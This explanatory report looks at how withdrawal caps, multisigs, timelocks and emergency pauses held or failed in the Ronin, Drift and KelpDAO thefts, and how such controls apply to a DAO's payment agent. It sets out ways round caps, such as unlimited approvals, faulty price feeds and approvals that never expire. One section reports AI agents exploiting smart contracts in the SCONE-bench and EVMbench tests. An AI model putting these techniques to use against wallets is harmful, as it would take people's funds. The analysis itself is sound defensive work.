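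On 6 August 2024, a faulty upgrade made the Ronin bridge misread how many votes a withdrawal needed. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports the first unauthorised withdrawal at 09:37 UTC and the second at 10:11. Ronin paused the bridge four minutes after the second withdrawal. The money went to bots that search for profitable transactions. Their operators had warned Ronin about the flaw, and they returned all the money the same day for a $500,000 reward.

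The Block quotes Ronin as saying the limit "effectively prevented further damage", and the amounts support this. The table compares them with the limits in Ronin's *Withdrawal limits*, which also appear in an earlier version of Ronin's manual.

| Token | Withdrawn | Manual review starts at | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether | About 3,996 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| USDC | Nearly 2 million | 2 million | 2.5 million |

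Both withdrawals were just small enough to avoid human review. The bridge held more than $850 million, so the $11.8 million withdrawn was about 1.4% of it. The vote count was broken and apparently could no longer stop any withdrawal, whatever its size, but the limits still applied.

Ronin's statement is too strong in one respect, since the total stopped at $11.8 million partly because the operators meant to return the money. The limits capped how much anyone could take that day, but they would have allowed another 504 ether and about 500,000 USDC, together worth roughly $1.7 million, and the other tokens on the bridge had their own allowances. The operators didn't take these in the 38 minutes before the pause. They may have been content to demonstrate the flaw, whereas a thief would probably have carried on.

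The quick pause also helped. In 2022 nobody noticed the theft for six days. With the same delay from that Tuesday morning, withdrawals could have used seven daily allowances, each worth about $13.5 million in ether and USDC at that day's price. The total would have been about $95 million, eight times what left the bridge but only a ninth of what it held.

Verichains' *Security Audit of Ronin Bridge Smart Contracts* (2024), a review that Ronin's developer commissioned after the incident, attributes the failure to a faulty script for deploying the upgrade. The limits survived partly by luck, since a different mistake in the same upgrade might have wiped them out. The auditors also found a critical flaw in how the bridge counted deposits, which the developers had fixed once before, accidentally reintroduced, and then fixed again. Withdrawal caps are useful against such surprises because they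 apply whatever the cause of the bad withdrawal.

Spending limits are much less useful against the people who control them. Ronin's 2022 design let an administrator reset the daily allowance early if honest users had used it up. A thief with that administrator's key could have reset it repeatedly, gaining another day's allowance each time. L2BEAT's *Ronin V3* reports that three of five keyholders could replace the bridge's code without delay, so they could also have removed the caps. Ronin has since moved to a different bridge system.

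### Limits that honest users keep reaching

Wormhole, a bridge that connects more than 30 blockchains, uses a limit called the Governor to cap the dollar value that can leave each one in any 24 hours. Transfers that would exceed the limit wait in a queue until earlier ones drop out of the 24-hour count. Very large transfers wait 24 hours even if they are within the limit.

The published evidence on the Governor mostly concerns its effects on ordinary customers. Wormhole (2024) reported that several blockchains were often at nearly 100% of their limits, which delayed transfers and frustrated users. Many of these users were moving money out and back in to profit from price differences or settle debts. Wormhole therefore began to count net flows for certain stablecoins, so that $1 million coming in cancels $1 million going out. It tested the rule on past transfers and found that net flows were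 far smaller than outflows alone.

Net counting can also let a thief take more than the limit. If the limit is $5 million and honest users bring in $3 million of those stablecoins, a thief can take out $8 million before the Governor delays anything. Wormhole argues that net counting lets it keep the limits lower. This may more than offset the extra loss, depending on how much higher the limits would otherwise have to be.

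Heavy traffic creates pressure to raise spending limits. In *Proposal to increase Governor limits for Sei Blockchain*, a participant in Wormhole's public discussions supported a rise to $5 million for Sei, a newer network where a token giveaway was attracting many users. They expected people to keep hitting the limit, however high Wormhole set it, for as long as the giveaway lasted, and advised against further increases until the network was more mature. The danger is that a limit rises with traffic and stays high after the traffic falls.

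Wormhole also says that no transfer waits longer than 24 hours. If that holds even when a thief has queued many times the limit, all the money leaves a day later unless someone intervenes. In that case, the Governor is closer to a timelock than to a cap. At Ronin, by contrast, a withdrawal large enough to need manual review could not go through until a person approved it. For an agent's wallet, rejecting a payment over the cap, or holding it until someone approves it, is safer than releasing it automatically the next day.

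### A role that bypassed the signers

One Safe wallet lost $6.45 million although it had a multisig. Its owners had delegated a role to another key, which let that key act without the usual signatures. The role was reportedly so permissive that the key could move the money on its own.

This case most closely resembles how an owner might connect an agent to a shared treasury. The DAO in the running example doesn't want three people to sign for every $500 invoice, so it gives its agent a role that lets it pay small bills alone. The signers then protect only the money that the role can't access. If the role can access everything, the wallet is only as safe as a single key, however many signatures it normally requires.

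An ordinary code audit may not find this kind of mistake. The modules in the Gnosis Pay theft had faulty code, but a module with correct code can still make any payment its settings permit. The owners would have been more likely to find the problem if they had listed every key that could move money without the full quorum, and the most each could move in a day. They could also have used the delegated key to try to send the wallet's whole balance on a test copy of the blockchain, which a correctly set limit would have blocked.

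A cap would have greatly reduced the loss, provided the same role couldn't change the cap. With a limit of $100,000 a day, stealing $6.45 million would have taken 65 daily allowances. If the owners had revoked the role within 24 hours, they would have lost at most two daily allowances, or $200,000.

### What the cap doesn't count

A cap that adds up transfers misses other ways of giving money away, such as token approvals. An approval permits another address to withdraw tokens from a wallet later, up to a stated amount. Signing it moves no tokens, so the cap counts it as zero. The approved address may then withdraw far more than the cap in a transaction that the agent never signs.

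Approvals are often unlimited so that users don't have to sign a new one each time. Unlimited approvals contributed to a loss at TrustedVolumes. Rekt reports that $5.87 million left in one transaction after a check on who could authorise trades failed. To close this gap, the cap has to count the full amount of an approval as spent when the agent signs it, and reject unlimited approvals. The same applies to web payments if the agent signs a permission that someone else submits later. Fireblocks advises owners whose agents visit untrusted sites to prefer permissions for an exact amount over those for "up to" an amount.

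A cap in dollars also depends on accurate token prices. Moonwell's faulty price feed valued a $2,200 token at $1.12. At that price, an agent with a daily cap of $100,000 could send about 89,000 of the tokens, worth $196 million, if it had that many. The cap would offer almost no protection, and no alert based on dollar amounts would go off.

Wormhole guards against this by using the higher of two prices, the current one from the data site CoinGecko and a minimum written into its software. With a minimum of $2,000, the faulty feed would have let the agent send 50 tokens, worth $110,000. The minimum has to keep up with the market, because if the token's real price has tripled since someone set it, a faulty feed lets through three times the cap. Trail of Bits' *Wormhole Governors and Watchers* (2023) noted that the Governor relies on a single outside source of prices but rated the finding only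 informational.

Ronin's later limits need no price feed because they are set in tokens, but their dollar value changes with the token's price. For example, 4,500 ether was worth about $11 million in August 2024 and would be worth $22 million if the price doubled. For an agent that pays contractors, the simplest way to avoid this problem is to hold only one stablecoin.

Small repeated losses are harder to deal with because every payment is within the rules. A thief who takes $2,000 a day from an agent with a $100,000 daily cap collects $730,000 in a year without coming near the limit. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that make payments, describes a level of autonomy at which an agent acts alone within set rules and people review its work periodically. For such an agent, the time between reviews largely determines how many spending periods a fault can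 affect. With a weekly review, an agent capped at $5,000 a day can lose eight daily allowances, or $40,000, even if the reviewer spots the problem immediately.

A monthly cap on top of the daily one would help. If the DAO normally spends $300,000 a month and sets the cap at $400,000, an agent spending its full $100,000 a day would reach the cap after four days. However, a thief could still take $2,000 a day without exceeding the spare $100,000, so someone has to compare payments with what the DAO ordered. Fireblocks suggests matching the blockchain's record of each payment with the seller's record, which avoids relying on the agent's own reports. This confirms that the payment arrived, but it doesn't detect a fraudulent seller, whose records would also show the payment.

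### Good payments that a cap blocks

Suppose the DAO has borrowed against its ether, and the price falls sharply overnight. The agent needs to add $300,000 in collateral within the hour or the lender's bots will seize the ether, but it can spend only $100,000 a day, so the cap causes the loss. L2BEAT lists a similar risk for the Ronin bridge, where badly set limits could freeze users' money.

The DAO could raise the cap to $300,000, but the higher cap would then apply every day. If it takes 26 hours to stop a faulty agent, the worst-case loss rises from $300,000 to $900,000. Assuming, for illustration, a 5% chance of such a fault each year and an agent that spends every dollar it can, the higher cap adds $30,000 to the expected annual loss. If the lower cap blocks two good payments a year, raising it is worthwhile only if each blocked payment would cost the DAO more than $15,000.

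A narrower exception usually costs less. The DAO could let the agent exceed the cap only to add collateral to the DAO's own loan, in a contract that the agent can't change. A hijacked agent could still lock up money there when the DAO needed it elsewhere, but it couldn't send the money to a thief unless it could also withdraw the collateral or borrow more against it. For unforeseeable payments, the signers could approve a single payment above the cap, or a higher cap that expires the same day, so that an increase made in a busy week doesn't become permanent.

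## What happens when the same keys control every check?

The trading platform Drift had a signing quorum and withdrawal limits, but on 1 April 2026 it still lost nearly all its customers' deposits. Both checks depended on the same five-member council, so anyone who could get two members to approve a change could also switch off the limits.

### The theft of 1 April

People used Drift, which ran on the Solana blockchain, to lend and to trade with borrowed money. Drift's council managed its settings through a 2-of-5 multisig without a timelock, so approved changes took effect immediately. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reports that attackers had misled two members into pre-approving a transfer of the council's powers. At about 16:05 UTC, the attackers used the approvals, relaxed the withdrawal limits and took about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over roughly 12 minutes.

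Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes Drift's first statement, which put the loss at about $280 million. Drift later listed $295.7 million in stolen assets. Early counts included at most $60 million in USDC, but Drift's list includes $71.4 million. That difference is enough to explain the gap between $285 million and the final figure.

Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that Drift held about $309 million in deposits just before the theft, so the attackers took more than 90% of them. It also reports that Drift first warned users around 18:10. Drift stopped the platform at 18:31, almost two and a half hours after the takeover.

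In June, Drift (2026) reported that Mandiant, a security firm it had hired, had conclusively attributed the attack to a North Korean group called UNC6862. *Drift Protocol 駭客將 6100 萬美元以太幣轉入 Tornado Cash* (方, 2026) says that TRM Labs and Chainalysis, two firms that trace cryptocurrency, instead name UNC4736, another group linked to North Korea. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* says the same attackers are believed to have robbed Radiant Capital, where they also misled signers without needing to steal their keys.

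### What customers and investigators recovered

Drift gave its customers one recovery token, DFX, for each dollar they had lost. Holders can exchange their tokens for a share of a recovery pool. The pool held about $3.1 million when claims opened on 1 October, according to Solana Compass' *Drift Protocol*, so a customer who had lost $1,000 could redeem their tokens for about $10. Those who redeem early give up any later payments.

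The stablecoin issuer Tether has committed up to $127.5 million and other partners up to $20 million. Even if all of that money reached customers, it would cover only half the loss. The rest has to come from the rebuilt exchange's revenue or from recovered funds. DL News reported that full compensation could take years.

The attackers converted most of the stolen money into ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it. They sent about 23,000 ether through the mixing service Tornado Cash in July and more on 20 October. Three tracking services counted the October transfers as 13,400, 19,600 and 25,700 ether. The highest count best fits the wallets' balances. The wallets held about 107,165 ether at the end of September, and subtracting 25,700 leaves about 81,465, which is within the reported range for the remainder.

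The few checks that still worked were outside the council's control. According to Drift's recovery plan, Circle froze about $3.4 million in USDC, and Wormhole's Governor, the bridge limit, held two transfers until late July. Together, the transfers were worth about $5.3 million at the prices in Drift's list. Wormhole says no transfer waits longer than 24 hours, but these were held for almost four months, so somebody may have extended the hold by hand. By the end of September, investigators and issuers had frozen about $9.2 million in all, or 3% of the loss.

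### Approvals that never expire

*Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that an ordinary signed transaction on Solana expires after roughly 90 seconds. If nobody submits it by then, the signers have to approve it again. Solana also lets people sign transactions that stay valid indefinitely, which is useful when they keep their keys offline. The Drift attackers relied on these.

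An attacker has to mislead enough signers at about the same time if approvals expire quickly, but if approvals never expire, the attacker can mislead one signer this week and another next month, then choose when to use both approvals. A signer who becomes suspicious in the meantime may be unable to withdraw an approval without help from whoever controls its validity, who at Drift could be the attacker.

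Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of misleading any given signer, independently of the others, and keep trying for 30 days. The table shows their chance of reaching the threshold.

| Threshold | If they need all the approvals on the same day | If approvals never expire |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2.9% | 39% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.03% | 11% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00015% | 1.8% |

In this example, a 2-of-5 wallet with one-day approvals is almost as safe as a 4-of-5 wallet whose approvals never expire. Expiry would help less in practice, because attackers can choose a day when several signers expect to approve something.

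Approvals also have to expire quickly. Drift changed its council on 27 March, which invalidated the approvals the attackers already had, so those they used on 1 April were at most about five days old. A one-week expiry would not have stopped the attack. A one-day expiry would have forced the attackers to mislead both members and take over within 24 hours.

Raydium, another trading platform on Solana, describes a stricter arrangement in which three of four signers must approve changes to its code and each transaction expires after a fixed time. Changes queued in a timelock can expire too. IPOR's *Timelocks and Execution Delays*, a manual for investment vaults, says that a queued change expires seven days after it could first take effect. Without such a limit, someone could announce a change, wait for the watchers to lose interest and carry it out months later.

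### Why a new council didn't end the danger

The membership change cancelled the approvals the attackers had obtained, but it didn't stop them from misleading people. By 30 March, three days later, they again had the approvals they needed from two members. Drift had planned the change to replace a member, not because it suspected an attack, so it had no particular reason to investigate what the old members had signed.

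QuillAudits, a security firm, notes that Drift set up the new council with a two-signature threshold and no timelock. The attackers therefore faced the same low barrier as before. BlockSec suggests the handover may also have helped them, since signers expect unfamiliar requests when a council changes.

A handover is safer if the new signers independently check every request before trusting it, and if nobody can make major changes for the first few days. Anyone replacing keys after a suspected compromise also needs to find out how the attacker reached the old signers, or the new ones may have the same weakness.

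### One authority over every setting

Drift's council could decide which tokens counted as collateral, which source supplied their prices and how much customers could withdraw. Four Pillars found that the attackers changed all three in a single transaction, and that the contract did not adequately cap the changes. Without these changes, the withdrawal limits would have slowed the theft even after the attackers took over the council.

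Auditors reviewed Drift's code several times between 2022 and 2024. According to Four Pillars, the code worked as they had verified, because it was designed to let the council make these changes. Code audits usually don't examine who holds the administrative keys or how carefully those people sign.

An owner can find this kind of dependence by listing, for every check, who can change it and how long a change takes. Suppose a payment has to wait for a time *a*, but the same people can abolish that wait after a time *s*. The shortest time in which they can make the payment is

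the smaller of *a* and *s*

If a payment must wait 48 hours but its signers can remove the delay immediately, the effective delay is zero. Likewise, a cap of $100,000 a day protects a $5 million treasury only for as long as it takes to raise the cap. Both checks also depend on how quickly signers can bypass them in less obvious ways, such as by replacing the contract's code.

Seven months before the theft, Trail of Bits' *Safer cold storage on Ethereum* (2025) argued that exchanges should build contracts that keep funds secure even after a thief has compromised a multisig's keys. The asset platform Centrifuge has taken a step in this direction. According to its *Guardian*, any change that grants new administrative powers must wait 48 hours, and other duties are divided between two separate multisigs. The division helps only if the two multisigs don't share too many signers.

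### Loosening a check has to wait

IPOR's rule is that "Tightening security is fast; loosening security is slow." An owner who discovers a threat should be able to lower a cap or lengthen a delay immediately, but raising the cap or shortening the delay should have to pass through the protection that the owner wants to weaken.

Timelock contracts can enforce this on themselves, as OpenZeppelin's does by accepting a new minimum delay only from its own queue.

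Morpho's *Timelock*, the manual for vaults built on a lending protocol, describes the same principle with different delays for different actions. Shortening any delay requires waiting out the current one. If that is 14 days, a thief needs 14 days to cut it to zero, the same time it would take to queue the harmful action directly. Cutting it in stages, first to seven days and then to zero, takes longer, at 14 + 7 = 21 days. However, after a cut to zero, every later action is immediate, so people who watch a queue should treat a request to shorten the delay as at least as dangerous as a large payment.

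IPOR points out that an administrator might get around a badly written rule by removing an account's role and then granting it again with no delay. Its contracts prevent this by setting a minimum delay for each critical role, and any reduction in that minimum is also delayed. They can also make a newly appointed account wait before it can act. IPOR recommends 14 days for owners and three days for those who manage a vault's settings. The minimum doesn't apply to accounts that already hold a role, so an owner who sets one must also renew the existing appointments.

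*ERC-XXXX Time-Delayed Access Control*, a draft Ethereum standard, is more rigid and prohibits a role from setting its own delay. If the role administers itself, only the contract's creator can set the delay, during deployment. This closes the loophole, but it could leave a project with a delay that turns out to be too short, whereas IPOR's owners can lengthen theirs later.

Letting people tighten checks immediately is also risky, because a thief who can lengthen a delay without limit could set it to a hundred years and lock out the honest owners. In the first version of Morpho's vaults, increases take effect at once, but after the initial set-up the delay can't exceed two weeks. In the second version, increases normally have to wait too, which slows a lockout but also slows an owner with a good reason to lengthen the delay. In either version, people can respond quickly in other ways. According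 to Morpho's *Emergency Procedures (Vaults V2)*, they can cancel a pending change or cut a cap to zero without waiting.

It isn't always clear whether a change tightens or loosens a check. A new price source might fix an error or introduce one, and a vote to replace a council member could be meant to remove a thief or to give a thief the seat. It's safer to treat these changes as loosening and delay them, although this also delays urgent repairs, as it did Moonwell's.

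The same rule lets an automated program act quickly without giving it much power. IPOR doesn't impose a timelock on the program that moves a vault's money between investments, because the program can use only approved destinations and amounts, and only roles that act more slowly can change those limits. The DAO in the running example could let its agent immediately lower its own $100,000 cap or remove a recipient from the allowlist. Raising the cap or adding a recipient would require the signers' approval and then the 48-hour delay.

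### Would a delay have saved Drift?

With a timelock, the transfer of the council's powers would have entered a public queue at 16:05 on a Wednesday. A 24-hour delay would have ended on Thursday afternoon, and a 48-hour delay on Friday afternoon. But the attackers had prepared for six months, according to Nexus Mutual, and could have chosen another time. If they had started at the same hour on Good Friday, two days later, a 48-hour delay would have ended on Easter Sunday.

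A two-day delay would have helped Drift only if someone had noticed the queued request. From 23 March, the blockchain showed signs of unusual approvals connected with council members, and QuillAudits, which sells security services, argues that monitoring could have flagged them. Nobody stopped the attack in the next nine days, so it would be optimistic to assume that two more days would have been enough without an alert. But a queued request to give an unknown address full control is much easier to recognise than those earlier signs, and a simple program could have warned every council member.

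The decision would also have been easier than judging a complicated upgrade, because the members could have called one another and found that none of them had knowingly proposed the transfer. The council could probably still have used its keys to cancel the transfer, since the signers had approved only particular transactions and BlockSec found no sign that the attackers had stolen the keys. But Crowell & Moring also describes compromised devices, so a canceller outside the council would have been safer.

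With an automatic alert and someone on call to cancel the change, a 24-hour delay would probably have been enough. A 48-hour delay would have left more room for a holiday weekend, and Four Pillars recommends at least that long for changes this important. The delay would also have had to cover the council's other powers, because otherwise the attackers might have sought approval to change the withdrawal limits directly.

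A higher threshold alone offers less certainty. The attackers misled enough members twice in about a week, but the public accounts don't establish how many they approached or how many refused. A 4-of-5 rule might have stopped them, or it might have delayed them by only a few weeks, because they could keep each approval until they had enough. Under that rule, Drift would also have lost control of its settings if any two members had lost their keys.

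A withdrawal limit that the council couldn't quickly raise might have saved the most money. Suppose Drift had let only 5% of its deposits leave in any 24 hours, and had required a 48-hour wait before anyone could raise that limit or introduce new code. Drift stopped the platform less than two and a half hours after the takeover, so the attackers could have taken about $15 million instead of $295 million. Drift would only have had to notice a theft in progress, which it did, rather than a request waiting in a queue. The limit would also have held back honest customers trying to leave, so it would have worked better with a way to process their withdrawals gradually.

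### What Drift changed

In its recovery plans, Drift promised timelocks and alerts for sensitive changes, separate devices for signing, and a ban on approvals that never expire. Signers would also have to check each transaction outside the interface that prepared it. These measures address both how signers were misled and the speed of what followed.

The exchange reopened as Velocity on 29 September 2026. According to Solana Compass, one group of signers, including outsiders, approves new code and another manages everyday settings, with delays built in. A separate key can stop the exchange but can't restart it. Gearbox's *Pausable/Unpausable admin* recommends the same division for its lending protocol, with one fast key for pausing and a multisig for reopening.

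The security firm OtterSec found no critical problems in Velocity's new code, but neither its audit nor the earlier ones covered the live settings or the administrative keys. Solana Compass couldn't confirm on the blockchain who controls upgrades, and it doesn't give the length of the delays. So customers still depend on Velocity's own account of who can switch off its protections.

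## Can anyone react fast enough to stop a theft?

A stop key like the one Velocity adopted after the Drift theft is useful only if its holder reacts before the money is gone. After the theft from KelpDAO in April 2026, KelpDAO, the lending protocol Aave and the security council of the rollup Arbitrum all used emergency powers against the thieves. Their responses took from 46 minutes to more than two days.

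### KelpDAO: the first three days

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. Its bridge held rsETH on Ethereum and released it after receiving a message that someone had destroyed the same amount on another blockchain. The messages went through LayerZero, a system in which services called verifiers confirm that each message is real. The bridge required only one verifier, which LayerZero ran. Attackers tampered with servers that supplied this verifier with blockchain data, and it confirmed a message that nobody had sent. The bridge then released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

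The timeline below combines BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) with the hours of the attack from LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 17:20 to 18:40 | The attack on the verifier's data sources, during which the bridge releases the rsETH |
| Within 46 minutes | KelpDAO pauses its contracts |
| 19 April | Aave's guardian freezes its rsETH markets |
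| 20 April | Aave freezes its ether markets on five networks |
| 21 April, 03:35 | Arbitrum's council moves 30,766 ether out of the thieves' reach |
| 21 April, 08:05 | The thieves begin to scatter ether on Ethereum |

KelpDAO's pause blocked an attempt to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $95 million, which would have increased the total stolen by about a third.

But the pause covered only KelpDAO's own contracts, and the thieves had already moved on to Aave. They deposited 89,567 rsETH there as collateral and borrowed about $200 million in ether, which they never repaid. Aave's software still valued the rsETH at its full market price. Aave also lent an unusually high share of that value, up to 93%, while a rival, Spark, lent up to 72%. Spark's limit would have reduced the amount the thieves could borrow by about $37 million without anyone having to react.

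Aave capped the total amount of rsETH that its customers could deposit, and had raised the cap nine days earlier, but the cap didn't limit how fast deposits could arrive. An hourly limit on new rsETH collateral would have slowed the thieves until somebody at Aave learned that KelpDAO had paused.

Arbitrum's council acted 57 or 58 hours after the theft. (Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) gives the time as 11:26 pm in New York on 21 April, but it must mean 20 April, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) came out at 12:26 am on the 21st.) The council saved about $71 million, almost a quarter of the amount stolen, largely because the thieves had left that ether on Arbitrum for more than two days. If they had moved it to Ethereum on the first night, no council could have retrieved it. The thieves began dispersing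 the ether they held on Ethereum four and a half hours after the freeze, and by the next morning they had dispersed or were dispersing 46% of the proceeds.

### Who chose a single verifier?

LayerZero blames KelpDAO, saying that it and others had advised KelpDAO to use several verifiers and that a second one would have rejected the forged message. KelpDAO replied that the single-verifier setup was LayerZero's own default. BlockSec quotes KelpDAO as adding that the defaults "were affirmatively confirmed as appropriate" when KelpDAO expanded to other networks.

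OpenZeppelin supports part of each side's case. LayerZero's guidance recommended several verifiers, but single-verifier setups were common among its customers and appeared in its default reference materials.

Both companies could have prevented the theft. KelpDAO was guarding hundreds of millions of dollars and could have added another verifier. LayerZero could see which customers relied on its verifier alone, since it began contacting them after the theft, but it kept confirming their messages until then. It now refuses to do so, and it could have refused just as easily a month earlier, which would have protected customers who never read the guidance.

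LayerZero also says there was "zero contagion" to other assets or applications. This may be true of other users of its messaging system, but OpenZeppelin estimates Aave's possible bad debt at $123 million to $230 million, depending on how the losses were shared.

A second verifier would have needed its own data sources, or the same tampering could have misled both. An outside observer could easily have detected the forgery because, according to BlockSec, the bridge on Ethereum had accepted message number 308 from a network that had sent only 307. A program that compared the two counts before each release would have stopped this forgery.

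### How long is the window for a rescue?

A blockchain transaction either completes in full or has no effect. If a theft fits into one transaction, as it did at Beanstalk, a guardian cannot interrupt it, because the theft has finished by the time anyone can see it in a block.

*SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou et al., 2023), the standard early measurement, covers 181 incidents between April 2018 and April 2022, with total losses of at least $3.24 billion. Of these, 103 (56%) took more than one transaction, which left defenders some time to respond. That figure is an upper limit on the share of attacks in which a pause could have helped, because the time between steps is useful only if someone notices the first step.

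The KelpDAO theft fits neither group exactly. The release of the 116,500 rsETH was a single transaction that nobody could have interrupted. The second attempt, the borrowing at Aave and the movement of the proceeds were separate steps, and different people could have stopped each one.

Later cases show how long the first effective response took. They are well-documented incidents, not a representative sample.

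| Incident | First effective response | What it could still save |
|---|---|---|
| Moonwell, February 2026 | 4 minutes | New borrowing, but not existing borrowers' collateral |
| Ronin, August 2024 | 38 minutes | The rest of the bridge's funds |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | 46 minutes | A second withdrawal of $95 million |
| Drift, April 2026 | Almost 2½ hours | Very little, since the thieves needed only 12 minutes |
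| KelpDAO's proceeds on Arbitrum | 57 or 58 hours | $71 million that the thieves had not moved |
| Ronin, March 2022 | 6 days | Nothing on the bridge |

Teams seem to have become faster since 2022, but the same response time can be good enough in one theft and useless in the next. KelpDAO's 46 minutes would have been far too slow at Drift. If thieves take an amount *x* in each step, with *t* minutes between steps, and the pause comes *R* minutes after the first, they get

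*x* × (1 + the number of whole intervals *t* that fit into *R*)

If a theft takes $10 million at each step, with a step every five minutes, a pause after 46 minutes limits the loss to $100 million and a pause after four minutes limits it to $10 million. No pause, however fast, prevents the loss from the first step, so the size of that step has to be limited in advance.

Software can sometimes intervene even in a single-transaction theft, because transactions on many networks are visible for a few seconds before they enter a block. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (2023), by Qin and colleagues, tested a program that copies a profitable pending transaction and tries to get the copy processed first. A rescuer could use it to take the money before the thief does and return it. Over a year of past data, the program could have imitated 13 known attacks on Ethereum and 22 on BNB Smart Chain, another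 network. But thieves can avoid this by sending their transactions privately to the companies that assemble blocks. A rescuer could also keep the money, as the operators of the bots involved in the 2024 Ronin case could have done.

### What AI changes about the speed of an attack

AI can't make a theft that takes one transaction much faster. It mainly shortens the time between a flaw appearing and someone discovering how to exploit it, which was 41 days at Nomad.

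Anthropic published SCONE-bench in December 2025 to measure how well AI agents can exploit smart contracts. Agents try to exploit 405 contracts on a private copy of the blockchain, all of which real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them (51%), taking $550 million in simulated funds. Some of the original attacks might have been in the models' training data, so a fairer test is the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after March 2025, of which the models exploited 19 (56%).

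Anthropic's researchers also gave two models 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The search with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or about $1.22 a contract, so a thief would have profited by roughly $200.

That profit is tiny, but a search of thousands of contracts paid for itself in 2025. If a model finds flaws in a proportion *f* of contracts and each contract costs *c* to examine, each flaw costs *c*/*f* to find, which here is $1,738. Halving the cost of the search or doubling the number of flaws it finds would make contracts holding less than $1,000 worth attacking.

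EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published in February 2026, tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit serious flaws, drawing on about 120 from professional audits. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on just over 70% of the exploitation tasks, compared with about a third for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Agents were worse at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. Developers have since released stronger successors to all the models in these two tests, so attackers can now do at least as well as these scores.

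Both benchmarks concern flaws in contract code, so neither shows that an agent could have carried out the KelpDAO theft, which relied on tampering with servers, or the Drift theft, which relied on deceiving people. The tests also use copies of a blockchain, where nobody is watching or pausing anything.

Defenders can run the same searches, but Gervais and Zhou argue in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025) that the economics favour thieves. If one contract in a thousand has a flaw, they estimate that an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000, while a defender breaks even at $60,000. A thief can keep everything, whereas an honest finder typically gets a reward of perhaps a tenth of the sum at risk. In their simulation of past attacks, a search that detects a flaw immediately has an 86% to 89% chance of succeeding, but after a week's delay the chance falls to between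 6% and 21%.

A project can close part of this gap by paying to have its code searched for flaws before deployment. At $1.22 a contract, a thousand searches of the same code would cost $1,220, less than most professional audits. After deployment, the project has to fix any flaw before an attacker exploits it, which is much harder if repairs take a week to pass a vote.

### What Aave's freezes cost

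Aave's guardian froze rsETH on 19 April to stop anyone else from borrowing against it. The next day, Aave froze ether too, on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base, Mantle and Linea. The ether markets held more than $6.7 billion, and most of their users had never owned rsETH. About $346 million of that was on Base, Mantle and Linea, where the thieves had borrowed nothing. Aave reopened its main Ethereum market on 21 April, but BlockSec counted five of six markets still frozen four days after the theft.

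BlockSec compares the freeze to closing the largest bank in town because thieves had defrauded a different one, but this blames the freeze for too much of the harm. By BlockSec's own account, borrowers had taken all the ether in the affected pools, so depositors couldn't have withdrawn any even without a freeze. At Aave, a freeze normally leaves withdrawals and repayments open. This one did harm by blocking new loans and the deposits of ether that could have refilled the pools.

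BlockSec also considers the second freeze unavoidable, because people could otherwise have used rsETH to drain ether on other networks. But it says the first freeze had already blocked new deposits of rsETH and loans against it, so it's unclear how much the second one added. The second freeze was still a sensible precaution, because Aave didn't know at the time how much of the rsETH was backed.

Aave's guardian acted within about a day, while Arbitrum's council took more than two days. These times suggest that a participant in Arbitrum's forum was wrong to contrast Aave's slow governance with Arbitrum's fast council. Aave's token holders would have been too slow, which is why Aave has a guardian.

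### Should software pause a contract by itself?

Even Moonwell's four-minute response was too slow to save most of the collateral its borrowers lost. A program can react within seconds, but it will also react to things that aren't thefts.

Suppose a lending protocol has a 5% chance of a multi-step theft each year, and an automatic pause catches 90% of these thefts, saving $20 million each time. The pause is then worth 0.05 × 0.9 × $20 million = $900,000 a year. If a false alarm costs customers $50,000, the pause is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than 18 false alarms a year. But if market crashes tend to trigger the pause, borrowers will be unable to add collateral just when they need to. If that costs them $1 million, even one false alarm a year outweighs the benefit of the pause.

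False alarms also make people careless. With one false alarm a month, fewer than one alarm in 250 would be real. Earlier false alarms were part of the reason nobody at Chainflip saw its monitor's warning in time.

The harm a pause does depends heavily on what it stops and for how long. A program could hold only unusually large withdrawals, for an hour at most, unless a person extends the hold. A mistaken hold that short would do little harm, and there would be little to gain from triggering one on purpose to trap other customers. Borrowers should still be able to repay loans and add collateral during a pause, since neither action takes money out of the protocol and blocking them rarely helps against a thief.

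Pauses can also fail because a program monitors only its own contracts. KelpDAO and Aave each had emergency powers, but Aave's guardian didn't freeze rsETH until the day after KelpDAO paused. If Aave's contracts had automatically refused new deposits of any token whose issuer had paused it, the thieves would have had 46 minutes at Aave instead of several hours. They might still have done most of their borrowing in that time, since BlockSec says they had already started.

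### A council that can move anyone's money

The thieves' ether on Arbitrum was in an ordinary account, and only they had the private key, but the council moved the ether without it. In a single transaction, the council replaced a contract on Ethereum that passes instructions to Arbitrum, used the replacement to send an instruction as if from the thieves' account, and restored the original. This changed no other account.

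Nine of the Arbitrum council's twelve members must sign, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, an April analysis by the law firm Travers Smith. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (November 2026) gives the same threshold, which is exactly the 75% that L2BEAT requires of a Stage 1 rollup.

BlockSec thinks the council made the right decision, but points out that the council could use the same method to move any asset from any address on Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum network. Only Arbitrum's governance norms prevent this. Travers Smith notes that the power was part of the design, although many users may not have known about it.

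The council sent the ether to an address from which, the Arbitrum Foundation says, only a further governance action can release it. This separates the people who freeze money from those who decide where it goes. But the separation is also a norm, because the DAO's method for releasing frozen funds is to temporarily replace the same contract again, which the council has the power to do on its own.

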